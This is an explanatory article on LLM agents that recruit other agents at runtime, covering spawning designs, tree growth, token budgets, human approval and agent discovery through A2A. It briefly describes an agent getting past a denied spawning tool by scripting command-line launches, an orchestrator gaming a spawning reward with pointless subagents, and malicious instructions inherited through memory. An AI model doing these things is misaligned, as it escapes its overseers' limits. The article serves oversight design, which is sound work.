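# Agents that recruit other agents at runtime: changing membership in groups of LLM agents, and how to oversee it

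## What counts as a member, and what counts as joining or leaving

An LLM agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can also take actions, such as querying a database, running code on the result, and trying again after finding an error. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness), where the harness is the software that connects the model to its tools, memory and other resources.

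A group is the set of agents that work on a shared task, or share a channel for messages, at a given time. Often one of them, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents for data analysis, likens this controller to a project manager. When an agent creates another during the task, the creator is the parent and the new agent is its subagent. An orchestrator is often a parent too, but it need not be, since it can coordinate agents that a person set up in advance.

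The usual argument for adding a second agent is that a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. Feng and colleagues argue that in a single loop, everything the task turns up competes for that space, and the steps run mostly one after another. A subagent with its own window can read forty documents and return a one-page summary, and several subagents can read at the same time. A developer may also want a different model for specialised work, an agent with access to data that the first one cannot reach, or an agent that did not write the draft to check it.

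In some systems, an agent can add other agents to the group or remove them while the task runs. No person has chosen the final group, so anyone who wants to oversee it first has to work out who is in it.

### Membership as a changing set

Membership is the set of agents that belong to a group at a given time. Call it M(t). A join adds an agent to the set and a leave removes one. If J(t) stands for the agents that join between one moment and the next, and L(t) for those that leave, then

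M(t+1) = (M(t) ∪ J(t)) \ L(t)

which reads: take the old members, add the arrivals, take away the departures. The number of members is a poorer measure than the set, because a group of five that loses one agent and gains another still has five. *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus* (2019), a paper in control theory, has separate symbols for the two: V_k for the set of agents active at step k, and n_k for how many there are. Surveys of LLM agents are less uniform. Feng and colleagues give the team a time index. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, define it as a plain list from a₁ to a_N, although they go on to describe systems whose teams grow during the task.

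An agent recruits another agent by causing it to join. It can do this by spawning (creating a new agent during the task) or by inviting (asking an existing agent to join). An agent's lineage is the chain of recruiters leading back to the first agent and the person who started it. M(t) alone does not contain the lineage, so reconstructing it requires a record of each join and its recruiter.

### Four ways to make up a group

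Suppose a city employee asks an agent whether the city's new bus lanes have shortened journeys. The work involves searching published studies, analysing traffic records and checking the draft answer.

With a fixed team, a developer sets up an orchestrator, a searcher, an analyst and a checker before the task starts, and M(t) stays the same throughout. Qi and colleagues call this static role allocation and note that the team cannot adapt when the task turns out to need something else. If the traffic records are scans that none of the four agents can read, the team cannot continue.

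With a fixed pool, the developer prepares, say, twelve agents, including a statistician and a translator, and the system activates those needed for each question. Membership changes, but only within the pool. A reviewer can examine all twelve agents beforehand, but can't realistically examine all 4,095 groups they could form.

When a system creates agents on demand, it has no list of agents to choose from. The orchestrator finds the scans, writes instructions for an agent that extracts tables from images, and starts that agent. Wang and colleagues describe this pattern as a parent agent splitting a task and creating a child agent for each part. A reviewer can therefore examine only the rules under which the system creates agents.

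In the last case, the newcomer comes from outside the group. The bus company runs its own agent to answer questions about timetables, and the orchestrator invites it. In the simulation that *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes, agents reply to an invitation, and a referee classifies each reply as consent or refusal before the group channel opens to those that consented. An outside agent can also arrive uninvited, by finding the group's message board and posting on it, as happened in the July 2026 incident among OpenAI agents, which has its own section. If nobody recruited such an agent, its lineage does not lead back to the city employee.

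Choosing agents from a pool is easy to confuse with creating them on demand. Qi and colleagues describe AutoAgents, an early LLM system, as choosing roles from a pool of available agents, while Feng and colleagues say it creates specialised roles for the task. A workable test is whether the agent's instructions existed before the task began. Real groups also combine these arrangements, and a team is no longer fixed if one of its members can create new agents.

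### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists studied groups that form during a task long before language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how a node, one processor in a network, can find others to do a piece of work. The node broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements and bid on one that suits them. The announcing node, now the manager, awards the contract to the bidder or bidders it ranks highest. In Smith's example of a simulated sensor network that maps vehicle traffic, node 25 asks for nodes that have a sensor and lie in area A. Node 42 replies with its position and three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract to use two of them.

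The protocol recruits only nodes that existed before the announcement. The choice is mutual because a node can decline to bid, whereas a spawned LLM agent cannot decline to join. Smith also let a contractor act as a manager by splitting its task and awarding the parts to other nodes. The resulting chain of contracts is an early form of lineage.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, defined membership by registration. FIPA (1997) approved a set of specifications that began with agent management. In the experimental version from FIPA (2001), each platform has a directory facilitator, where agents advertise services, and a single agent management system, which lists the agents on the platform and decides whether a newcomer may register. An agent can be listed because the platform created it, because it migrated there, or because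 it is based elsewhere and asked to register. Registration gives the agent permission to send and receive messages through the platform, and the agent's life cycle on the platform ends when it deregisters.

A join is therefore an event with a time, an authority and a consequence, which is more than many later systems offer. But although FIPA requires every agent to have at least one owner, the ownership field in the agent's entry is optional, and there is no field for a recruiter.

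Control theorists have studied how changing membership affects a group's behaviour. *Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2017) considers agents that each hold a number and keep averaging it with a partner's. Arrivals and departures keep disturbing the numbers, so the group never settles on a final state. According to the paper, engineers can analyse such a system as if its membership were fixed when arrivals and departures are rare compared with the pace of the process. An LLM group that recruits several times within one task may well not meet that condition. If so, testing the group with one set of members gives only weak evidence of how it will behave after the membership changes.

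Two systems brought changing membership to LLM agents in 2023. In *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), one agent acts as recruiter. It reads the goal and writes descriptions of the experts needed, and the system prompts one agent with each description. The experts discuss the problem and act, and then an evaluator, who may be a person or another agent, compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, the recruitment stage uses the evaluator's feedback to adjust the group for the next round.

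On ten tasks that each needed at least two tools, an AgentVerse group completed nine and a single agent of a common design completed three. It is hard to attribute this gap to the extra members, because AgentVerse also added an evaluation stage that the single agent lacked. Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison between AgentVerse with one agent in the discussion and with several. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 scored 87.2 alone and 89.0 as a group. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the group did worse than the single agent on two of three tests of understanding and reasoning. Agents with a correct answer sometimes abandoned it after mistaken criticism from another agent, which accounted for roughly 10% of the errors on the mathematics test.

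*A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a system, DyLAN, that starts with a pool of agents. In a trial run, the agents rate one another's contributions. DyLAN passes these ratings back from the last round to the first to give each agent an importance score, then keeps the agents with the highest scores. Partway through the task itself, another model ranks the answers and drops the weakest agents, so the group can only shrink. Work stops when more than two thirds of the agents in a round agree, or after a set number of rounds. Using GPT-3.5-Turbo, DyLAN solved 82.9% of a set of coding problems on the first attempt, compared with 73.2% for a single call to the model, but it needed about 17 calls per problem.

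Since then, changing membership has become an ordinary design goal. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) lists support for it as a requirement, *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) includes systems in which even the number of agents can change, and current products include tools for spawning agents. Garnier's *Agentic Hives* (2026) nonetheless claims that current systems run with a fixed number of agents and roles set at design time. AgentVerse is a counterexample to the claim about roles, and the parent-and-child systems in Wang and colleagues' survey are counterexamples to the claim about the number of agents.

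### Hard cases

Suppose the orchestrator starts an agent to find the date on which the bus lanes opened. The agent searches three websites, returns a date and ends within forty seconds. The orchestrator sends a request and gets back a result, just as it would when calling a search tool. Liu and colleagues count independent tools such as code interpreters as agents, which would remove the distinction between the two cases, but Feng and colleagues treat tools as shared resources outside the team.

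The second usage fits better with the definition of an agent. A code interpreter executes what it receives, with no model in a loop to choose the next step. The date-finder chose which websites to open, so it was an agent, and a member for forty seconds. Someone who lists the members once a minute may never see it, because it can join and leave between two lists. Only a record of every join and leave is certain to include it. The objection to counting such agents is that they clutter the record. A group that divides its reading among 200 of them produces 200 joins and 200 leaves, which could hide the one that matters. A register can reduce this problem by noting what each agent was able to do.

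Suppose the analyst fills its context window, and the software clears the window and restarts the loop from the original instructions. Neither FIPA nor Garnier covers this case, but both cover related ones. Garnier separates an agent's base prompt and configuration from its internal state, and a wipe changes only the state. Under FIPA's rules, a suspended agent stays registered while the platform holds or forwards its messages, so an interruption does not end membership. On that reading, the analyst is the same member throughout, with the same name, permissions and lineage. The record should still include the wipe, because the analyst may have lost instructions it received partway through, such as one from the orchestrator to leave passengers' names out of the results.

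If the software instead ends the analyst and starts a second one with the first one's notes, one agent has left and another has joined, even if the work continues smoothly. A list of names could show them as one continuous member, because FIPA lets a platform give a deregistered agent's identifier to another agent. Lineage can also leave out the first analyst. If the orchestrator started both analysts, the second one's lineage leads directly to the orchestrator, even though much of what it acts on came from the first. If the first analyst copied a malicious instruction from a web page into its notes, the second would receive it, and a list of recruiters would not show how. The record therefore needs to include the source of any inherited memory alongside the recruiter's name.

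The last case is an agent that reads the group's message board but never posts. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, an agent that declines an invitation stays outside the group channel but can still exchange messages with the inviter, so contact alone does not amount to membership. Reading alone does not either, since otherwise every web crawler that read a public board would be a member. But an agent that reads a task on the board and carries it out has joined, because it is working on the shared task, even if it was never invited or admitted and never sent a message. Evidence that it joined would have to come from the board's access log or from what the agent does elsewhere.

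How much these distinctions matter for oversight depends on what the agent has and what it can do. The ability to recruit matters most, because a member that has it can change M(t) again, so one unrecorded join can lead to many. Permissions matter almost as much. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contrasts vehicles that join a platoon to improve traffic flow with an agent that joins an institution and gains rights and obligations by doing so. The second kind of join changes what the agent may do, which is a reason for someone to decide on it beforehand. An agent with lasting memory can take the group's data with it when it leaves, and can bring in whatever earlier users or web pages put in that memory. An agent with its own goals, meaning instructions from outside the group, can be drawn away from the task. For example, the bus company's agent may have orders to present the company's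 punctuality in a good light.

An overseer loses little by treating the date-finder as a tool call if the agent has read-only search, no lasting memory and no power to recruit. But if it can spawn other agents, it could leave ten of them running after its own forty-second run ends.

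## How an agent creates new agents during a task, and what limits the number

An agent creates another by making a tool call. The parent's model writes a structured request, and the harness starts a second loop that has its own instructions and context window. When that loop ends, the parent receives text. Designs differ mainly in what the request contains and how often the parent may send one.

### One spawn, step by step

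Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, reduce the request to four parts. They write an agent as

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

where I is the instruction, C is the context (the background material the agent starts with), T is the set of tools it may use and M is the language model that runs it. The conference abstract of *AOrchestra* has the same parts in a different order, as (Model, Task, Tools, Context).

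In the bus-lane example, the orchestrator decides to treat the scanned traffic records as a separate job. It writes an instruction (I) for the new agent to copy the journey times from sixty scanned pages into a table and mark every figure it cannot read. As context (C), it includes the file names and a note that the column headings changed in 2024, but leaves out everything it has learned from published studies. The tools (T) are an image reader and a tool for writing files, and the model (M) is a cheap one that reads images well. The orchestrator then issues the command Delegate(Φ), and the harness starts the agent.

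When the subagent finishes, the orchestrator gets back a short summary, any files the subagent produced, and error messages if something failed. It adds these to its own history, then either issues another Delegate or ends the task with Finish(y), where y is the answer. It has no other actions, so it can't open a file or a web page itself. Ruan and colleagues allowed ten delegations per task and fifty steps per subagent, for a total of 500 steps, the same limit they gave the systems they compared it with. Only the orchestrator can use Delegate, so the tree of agents is one level deep.

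The sixty pages never enter the orchestrator's context window, so the orchestrator depends on the summary. In the experiments, a separate model summarized the record of each subagent's steps. If the subagent misreads a column and the summary omits the problem, the orchestrator will not find out unless it sends another agent to check.

Ruan and colleagues also tested how much background the orchestrator should pass to its subagents. They used 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web searches and work with files. The subagents received the instruction alone, the orchestrator's whole history, or a selection from that history. The reported averages are 86%, 84% and 96%, but the scores by difficulty level in the same table work out to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. The selection still scored highest, but a lead of four questions could easily be chance.

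An agent that checks someone else's work may do better with less background. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users who want an unbiased analysis to ask for a subagent that has not seen the earlier discussion.

### Deciding when to split the work

AOrchestra leaves the decision to split to the orchestrator's model. Costa (2026), in *AgentSpawn*, proposes a formula for coding agents instead. While an agent works, software tracks five measures:

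- how many files have to change together
- how complex the most complicated function is
- how many tests fail after a change
- how full the context window is
- how uncertain the model is about its next action

The software rescales each measure to lie between 0 and 1 and adds them up with weights:

S = 0.30 × files + 0.20 × complexity + 0.25 × failed tests + 0.15 × context + 0.10 × uncertainty

The agent creates a child agent when S exceeds 0.7, and the highest measure determines the child's speciality. For example, the agent creates a debugging agent when many tests fail.

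These weights make spawning rare. If the two heaviest measures are at their maximum and the others are at zero, S is only 0.55, so at least three measures have to be high at once for an agent to spawn another. An agent with a full context window and no other difficulty scores 0.15 and continues alone, even though a full window is the usual argument for adding an agent.

The software scores each item in the parent's memory for relevance and passes those above 0.5 to the child. In a typical repair across several files, this reduces the memory passed on from 87,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 51,000. If two children change the same lines of code, a language model tries to reconcile the versions, and the parent handles any remaining conflicts.

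Costa reports that AgentSpawn completed 67% of tasks, compared with 45% for a single agent. AgentSpawn used 54% more tokens and, despite the parallel work, took 26 minutes per task instead of 18. These results are weak evidence. Going from 45% to 67% is a relative gain of 49%, but another table gives gains of 97%, 85% and 74% on the three benchmarks, and no average of those could be as low as 49%. Costa also leaves learning the formula's weights to "a full implementation", so it is unclear how much of the design the experiments tested. The formula is still a useful example of a spawning rule that a reviewer can examine before the task starts, which is not possible when a model judges whether to spawn.

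### Spawning in current products

OpenAI offers spawning as a beta feature of its API. As of November 2026, the documentation lists six actions for an agent: create a subagent, send a message to another agent, give an existing subagent more work, wait for updates, interrupt another agent, and list all the agents in the tree. Each agent's name is a path that shows its lineage. For example, /root/reviewer spawned /root/reviewer/tester.

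All subagents share the model and tools that the developer specified in the request, so the parent chooses only two of AOrchestra's four parts, the instruction and the context. By default, up to three subagents can be active at once across the whole tree. Developers can raise this number as far as they like, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the tree's depth or the total number of subagents created during a run.

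Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the parent more choice. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes subagents that have their own context windows, instructions and tools, and can run on a cheaper model than the parent's. Subagents can have subagents of their own. A user can define a type of subagent in advance by writing a file with its name, purpose, tools and model. Claude matches tasks to the descriptions in these files.

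This resembles the fixed pool of agents described earlier, except that it can grow during a task. A user can ask Claude to write a new subagent definition, and the running session usually detects it within seconds. A general-purpose subagent handles work that no definition covers. Users who want no delegation can deny Claude the tool that starts subagents.

Claude Code can also form teams of full sessions that message one another directly. This feature is off by default, and users turn it on by setting a configuration variable.

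A program can also start agents. Claude Code has a mode that runs without a person present and takes its prompt and agent definitions from the command line, and a short script could repeat that command several hundred times. An agent with command-line access could in principle run such a script, so denying it the spawning tool does not by itself stop it from starting other agents.

### Models trained to spawn

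Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, went further and trained a model to spawn subagents. *Kimi K2.5*, the company's announcement of the model, describes groups of up to 100 subagents, none of them defined in advance, that together make as many as 1,500 tool calls.

The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains the method. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward. Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents run on earlier, frozen versions of the model, because a group can reach the right answer despite one subagent's mistake, and it would be hard to work out which agent deserved the reward. The orchestrator's reward is

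r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Without it, the orchestrator tends to settle into doing everything alone, which the Kimi team calls serial collapse. But an orchestrator could earn that reward by starting many subagents with nothing sensible to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term measures how well the group did the task. During training, the team gradually reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving only the last term.

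The team also limits how long each attempt may take, using a measure called critical steps. For each stage of the work, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps. The total work is 63 steps, of which 41 are critical steps. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 20 steps keeps the total at 63 but reduces the critical steps to 21. If the orchestrator then adds fifty subagents that each take five pointless steps, the total rises to 313 while the critical steps stay at 21. The report notes that such extra agents bring little benefit under this measure. The measure doesn't penalize them either, so it limits time but not group size or cost.

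On searches across many sources, the group was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and scored 79.0% on F1, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. F1 combines how many of the wanted items a system finds with how many of its finds are correct. The number of agents working in parallel rose during training. The prompts never told the model to divide the work, but the team chose tasks that are difficult to finish one step at a time within the limit they are given.

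Ruan and colleagues found a similar effect with a simpler method. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to orchestrate subagents running on a stronger model by imitating 2,000 example runs. Its GAIA score rose from 57% to 68%. It also made 56% more attempts, and the cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68. How readily a model creates subagents depends partly on its training, so an overseer can't judge it from the prompt alone.

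### When extra agents are worth the cost

The most careful comparison of groups with single agents concerns fixed groups. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and group structure. They used the same tools and prompts for all of them, and allowed each group the same total number of steps as the single agent. In one of the four kinds of group, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. The other three had an orchestrator, discussion among equals, or both.

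| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a group, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%. Groups did well in financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the effects on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent built a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. In a group, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft, although only the crafting was necessary.

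Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still uses tokens. The groups used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent. The threshold is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. On the office tasks, a single agent's success rate was already well above 45%, and one kind of group still did slightly better.

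AOrchestra did well in areas where Kim and colleagues found losses. With Gemini-3-Flash, it solved 82% of a sample of software repairs, compared with 64% for ReAct, a simple single-agent loop. On command-line tasks, it scored 53%, compared with 34% for the best competing system. These results don't show that more agents are better value, because each system was limited to 500 steps but their spending differed greatly. On GAIA, AOrchestra scored 80% at a cost of $0.79 per task, about eleven times the $0.07 per task that ReAct cost to score 49%.

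Spending more on one agent might have produced much of that gain. Given three attempts per question, ReAct was right at least once 66% of the time. This would cost about $0.21, although someone would have to recognise the correct answer. OpenHands, a more elaborate agent platform running the same model, also scored 66% with only one attempt. With a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the lightweight Mini-SWE agent beat AOrchestra on software repair by 84% to 76%.

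The two papers therefore answer different questions. Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents equal allowances of steps, but their groups had a fixed membership of at most four agents and ran on 2025 models. An orchestrator that spawns agents only when necessary might have left the Minecraft wall to a single agent. Ruan and colleagues tested spawning on demand, but not at equal cost. A fair test of runtime spawning would have to let an orchestrator spawn agents on demand and compare it with a single agent at equal cost.

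Even in work that divides well, the best group size depends on whether one measures tokens per agent or total tokens. In the web development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Total tokens kept growing beyond that point, so a group of eight did not necessarily finish the job with the fewest tokens.

In line with these results, OpenAI's documentation recommends several agents for independent pieces of work, and one agent when each step depends on the last or when several agents would compete to change the same thing. In the bus-lane task, four agents could divide forty published studies between them. One agent should then decide whether the lanes shortened journeys, because that decision requires all the findings together.

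### How fast a tree grows, and what stops it

Suppose each agent spawns b children and spawning stops at depth d, with the first agent at depth 0. The number of agents in the full tree is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

| Children per agent (b) | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 364 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 111,111 |

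Most of the agents are in the bottom layer, which holds 243 of the 364 and 100,000 of the 111,111. Removing one layer therefore greatly reduces the total, and miscounting the layers by one greatly changes it. Costa limits AgentSpawn to three levels (parent, child and grandchild), which is d = 2 in the formula. With four children per agent, that allows 21 agents. Someone who read the limit as d = 3 would allow 85.

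A depth limit alone does not contain the cost, because at d = 1 an orchestrator can still create ten thousand children. A limit on the number of children solves this only if it counts every child the agent ever creates, and many limits count only active ones. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, allows each agent five active children by default. If each child finishes in two minutes, an agent can start 150 in an hour without exceeding five at once. A limit like this caps the size of M(t), the membership at time t, but not the number of joins.

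The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each agent or to the whole tree. In OpenClaw, each agent that can spawn has its own limit on active children, so five children could have 25 active children between them if the depth limit permits it. OpenAI's default of three active subagents covers all descendants, however deep the tree. This limits how fast the subagents use tokens. If each uses 10,000 tokens a minute, together they use at most 30,000 a minute, but the total keeps rising for as long as the run lasts.

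A budget for the whole tree does limit the total. Suppose the first agent receives a million tokens, and every agent must supply its children from its own share. What an agent uses plus what it gives its children can't exceed what it received, so the whole tree can't use more than a million tokens, whatever the values of b and d. If each agent instead received a fresh allowance of 100,000 tokens, the tree of 364 agents could use 36.4 million and the tree of 111,111 about 11.1 billion.

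Dividing the token budget also limits the number of agents. Suppose the first agent has a million tokens, and every agent keeps half its tokens and divides the rest among ten children. The children receive 50,000 each, the grandchildren 2,500 and the great-grandchildren 125, which is too few for useful work. If the system requires every agent to keep at least 5,000 tokens for itself, a million tokens can support at most 200 agents.

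A simpler method is to have all the agents share one usage limit. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, subagents' requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation. A shared limit also caps the total, but one busy branch can use all of it and leave nothing for the others, whereas with separate shares only that branch would run out.

With separate shares, the parent has to guess each child's needs in advance, and a child may run out of tokens just before it finishes. Returning unspent tokens to the parent helps, but a strict budget can still make the results worse. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the groups' poor performance on tasks with many tools to a fixed allowance that left each agent too few tokens. A budget also can't replace limits on permissions, because it measures only the use of the model, and an agent can delete a database with very few tokens.

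Any of these limits is stronger when software enforces it. OpenAI suggests that developers who want less spawning instruct the model not to create subagents unless the user asks for them, but the model may not follow that instruction. OpenClaw gives agents at the maximum depth no spawning tools. If an operator lowers the depth limit, agents in existing sessions at or beyond the new limit also lose those tools, so the operator can stop a running tree from growing deeper.

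### Whether people can approve each spawn

Another possible limit is to require a person to approve every new agent. Suppose each request takes thirty seconds to review. The tree of 364 agents needs 363 approvals, which would take about three hours. The tree of 111,111 would take about 926 hours, or 23 forty-hour weeks. Even the 100 subagents in Moonshot AI's announcement would take 50 minutes, and the main attraction of that system is speed. The requests would also tend to arrive in batches, since the purpose of spawning is often to start several agents at once. A person under time pressure might well approve a whole batch unread, and those requests would then be recorded as approved even though nobody had reviewed them.

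Some products also have no obvious point at which to ask a person before creating an agent. In OpenAI's system, the developer's program runs the functions the developer has defined, so it can pause for a person's decision before any agent uses one. But OpenAI's servers create subagents without going through the developer's program. A developer can therefore have a person review a subagent's use of those functions more easily than its creation.

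People can approve a group's rules more easily than they can approve each agent that joins it. One option is to review types of subagent in advance. In Claude Code, an organisation's administrators can supply subagent definitions that take priority over users' definitions of the same name. The reviewer sees the subagent's standing instructions and tools, but not the task that the parent agent will later write for it.

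Another option is for a person to approve only the first level of new agents, which takes three decisions instead of 363 when b = 3 and d = 5. This works only if the descendants can't obtain more tools or tokens than the person approved for their branch.

For the bus-lane task, the city employee could agree at the start to a total of twelve agents with read-only access to the traffic records and a shared limit of one million tokens. The orchestrator would then need the employee's approval again only to exceed those terms or bring in an outside agent, such as the bus company's.

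## How an agent brings in agents that already exist, and how far it can trust them

The city employee has good reason to want a say over the bus company's agent, because someone else chose its model and wrote its instructions. But before approval becomes an issue, the orchestrator has to find the agent, learn what it offers and send it work in a form it can read. Two open protocols cover these steps. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects an agent that has a task with an agent that can do it, while the Open Floor Protocol manages a conversation among several agents.

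### Sending a task through A2A

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. In November 2026, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). Version 1.0 renamed or restructured many fields, so guides from 2025 are a poor source for the details.

An exchange starts with an agent card, a machine-readable file that describes the agent. The bus company puts the card at a fixed path on its web domain, so anyone who knows the domain can find it. The card gives the agent's name and provider, the addresses where it accepts requests, the ways a client can authenticate, and a list of skills. Each skill has a description, tags, and often example prompts.

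The orchestrator downloads the card and finds a skill called, say, "journey times by route and date". It authenticates and sends a message asking for the times on six routes before and after the bus lanes opened. The bus company's agent can answer at once or create a task with its own identifier. A task starts as submitted, moves to working, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause while the agent waits for more information or for someone to authorise a step. The agent returns the finished table as what A2A calls an artifact.

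The agent can turn the work down, like a node in Smith's protocol. But an A2A client picks an agent based on its card and asks it directly, rather than announcing the job and collecting bids.

A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the client sees a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The bus company's agent could therefore divide the work among five agents of its own, and the orchestrator would still see a single task in progress. A membership register kept by the city would list only one of the six agents at work.

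A2A also does not keep a list of members. An identifier can group related tasks and messages into one conversation, but if the orchestrator also hires a weather agent, the two hired agents may never learn of each other. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a task's client can see the task's state, and that a card is a static description. A card can therefore list an agent that is no longer running.

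### What registries add

The orchestrator first needs a way to find the bus company's agent. A2A's guide to discovery describes three ways. The client may already know the agent's domain, a developer may have written the agent's details into the client's configuration, or the client may search a registry, which is a catalogue of agent cards.

*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, distinguishes discovery before a task begins from discovery during it. This matters for oversight because an orchestrator that searches a registry halfway through a task may bring in an agent that nobody at the city has heard of.

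A registry makes agents searchable by skill, tag or provider, much as FIPA's directory facilitator did within a single platform. The registry's operator can decide which agents to include, show full cards only to known partners, and remove agents. A2A does not define a standard way to query registries, so a client written for one may not work with another.

Searching by skill is also inexact. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare notes that A2A does not define what skills mean. A skill consists of a name, tags and examples, and a model or a hand-written table has to match these to the task. Two agents could both offer "route analysis" even though one compares journey times and the other plans parcel deliveries.

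*ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes a common format for describing agents and tools and searching for them across many registries. It was at version 0.91 in August 2026. An agent that chooses by reading every available description soon fills its context window, so the proposal moves the search to a separate service. That service can also use information such as the publisher's identity and how often others use the agent. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* explains that organisations publish catalogues under their own domain names and registries index them. Google's own registry product can also enforce rules on which outside services a company's agents may contact.

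A search service of this kind influences which agents join the group. If an orchestrator always invites the top result, whoever ranks the results in effect decides which agents get in, and an overseer who reviews only the orchestrator's instructions will miss that.

Public discovery is still small and untidy. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue by the directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers that serve a card. Of these, 258 (61%) pass its structural checks, 124 fail and 36 still use the old path. These figures don't support the page's conclusion that most published cards are not really A2A. The catalogue may also be failing some valid cards, because it treats a field called "supportedInterfaces" as an error, while both Rijo and Ghumare give that as the correct name in version 1.0.

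### Inviting an agent to a conversation

Under the Open Floor Protocol, an agent called the convener runs the conversation. Suppose the city wants its checker, the bus company's agent and an agent from a cyclists' association to argue over the draft findings. The convener invites all three. It grants the floor, the right to speak, to one agent at a time, takes it back when a turn runs too long, and can remove an agent from the conversation.

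An agent that loses the floor is still a member of the group and can wait for another turn. In their proposal for status reporting, Gosmar and colleagues record the floor separately from the task for this reason, so an agent can be working and queuing to speak at the same time.

Unlike an A2A client, the convener can identify who is in the conversation, but the group also depends on it. Gosmar and colleagues mention a convener that stops yielding the floor and a participant that never gets it. In the city's debate, if the convener never called on the cyclists' agent, the discussion would be unbalanced even though the membership list looked balanced.

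### Three questions about a newcomer

An orchestrator can invite an agent into the group without knowing whether to trust it. To decide that, it needs to know whether the agent is who it says it is, whether it can do what it claims, and whose interests it serves. Evidence about one of these is often little help in judging the others.

| Evidence | Who is it? | Can it do the job? | Whose interests does it serve? |
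|---|---|---|---|
| Signed card | The holder of a particular key approved this card | Only what its operator claims | Names a provider, but not the agent's instructions |
| Test task | Nothing | How it did on similar work | Little, if it can tell which answers are checkable |
| Reputation score | Ties past conduct to a name, not to an owner | How it did for others, if the raters are genuine | How it treated clients whose interests may have differed |
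| Operator's guarantee | Depends on knowing who the operator is | A remedy if the work is bad | A promise that may be hard to enforce |

#### Identity

To sign a card, the bus company first puts it into a standard form, with a set order and spacing, so that cards with the same content are identical character for character. It then computes a signature from the card and a private key. The orchestrator puts the downloaded card into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed only the address that receives the requests in a copy of the card.

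The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare says signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish identity, and the client has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

Ghumare's reading is the safer one. An impostor can write a card in the bus company's name, sign it with its own key and tell clients where to find the matching public key, and every step of the check will succeed. The signature helps establish identity only if the orchestrator knows from another source which key is the company's, for example because the city recorded it when it signed a contract with the company.

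Signatures are also optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, so a client that requires them will reject some honest agents. A signature covers only the card, so a company could give its agent a new model and new instructions without changing the card, and the signature would still be valid.

The bus company, in turn, needs to know who is asking for its data. A2A clients authenticate themselves by one of the methods listed on the card. For web requests in general, Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* describes an experimental protocol in which an agent signs each request. Google was signing only some requests from some of its agents, so an unsigned request could still come from a real Google agent. Google advised websites to keep relying on older checks such as IP addresses.

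#### Ability

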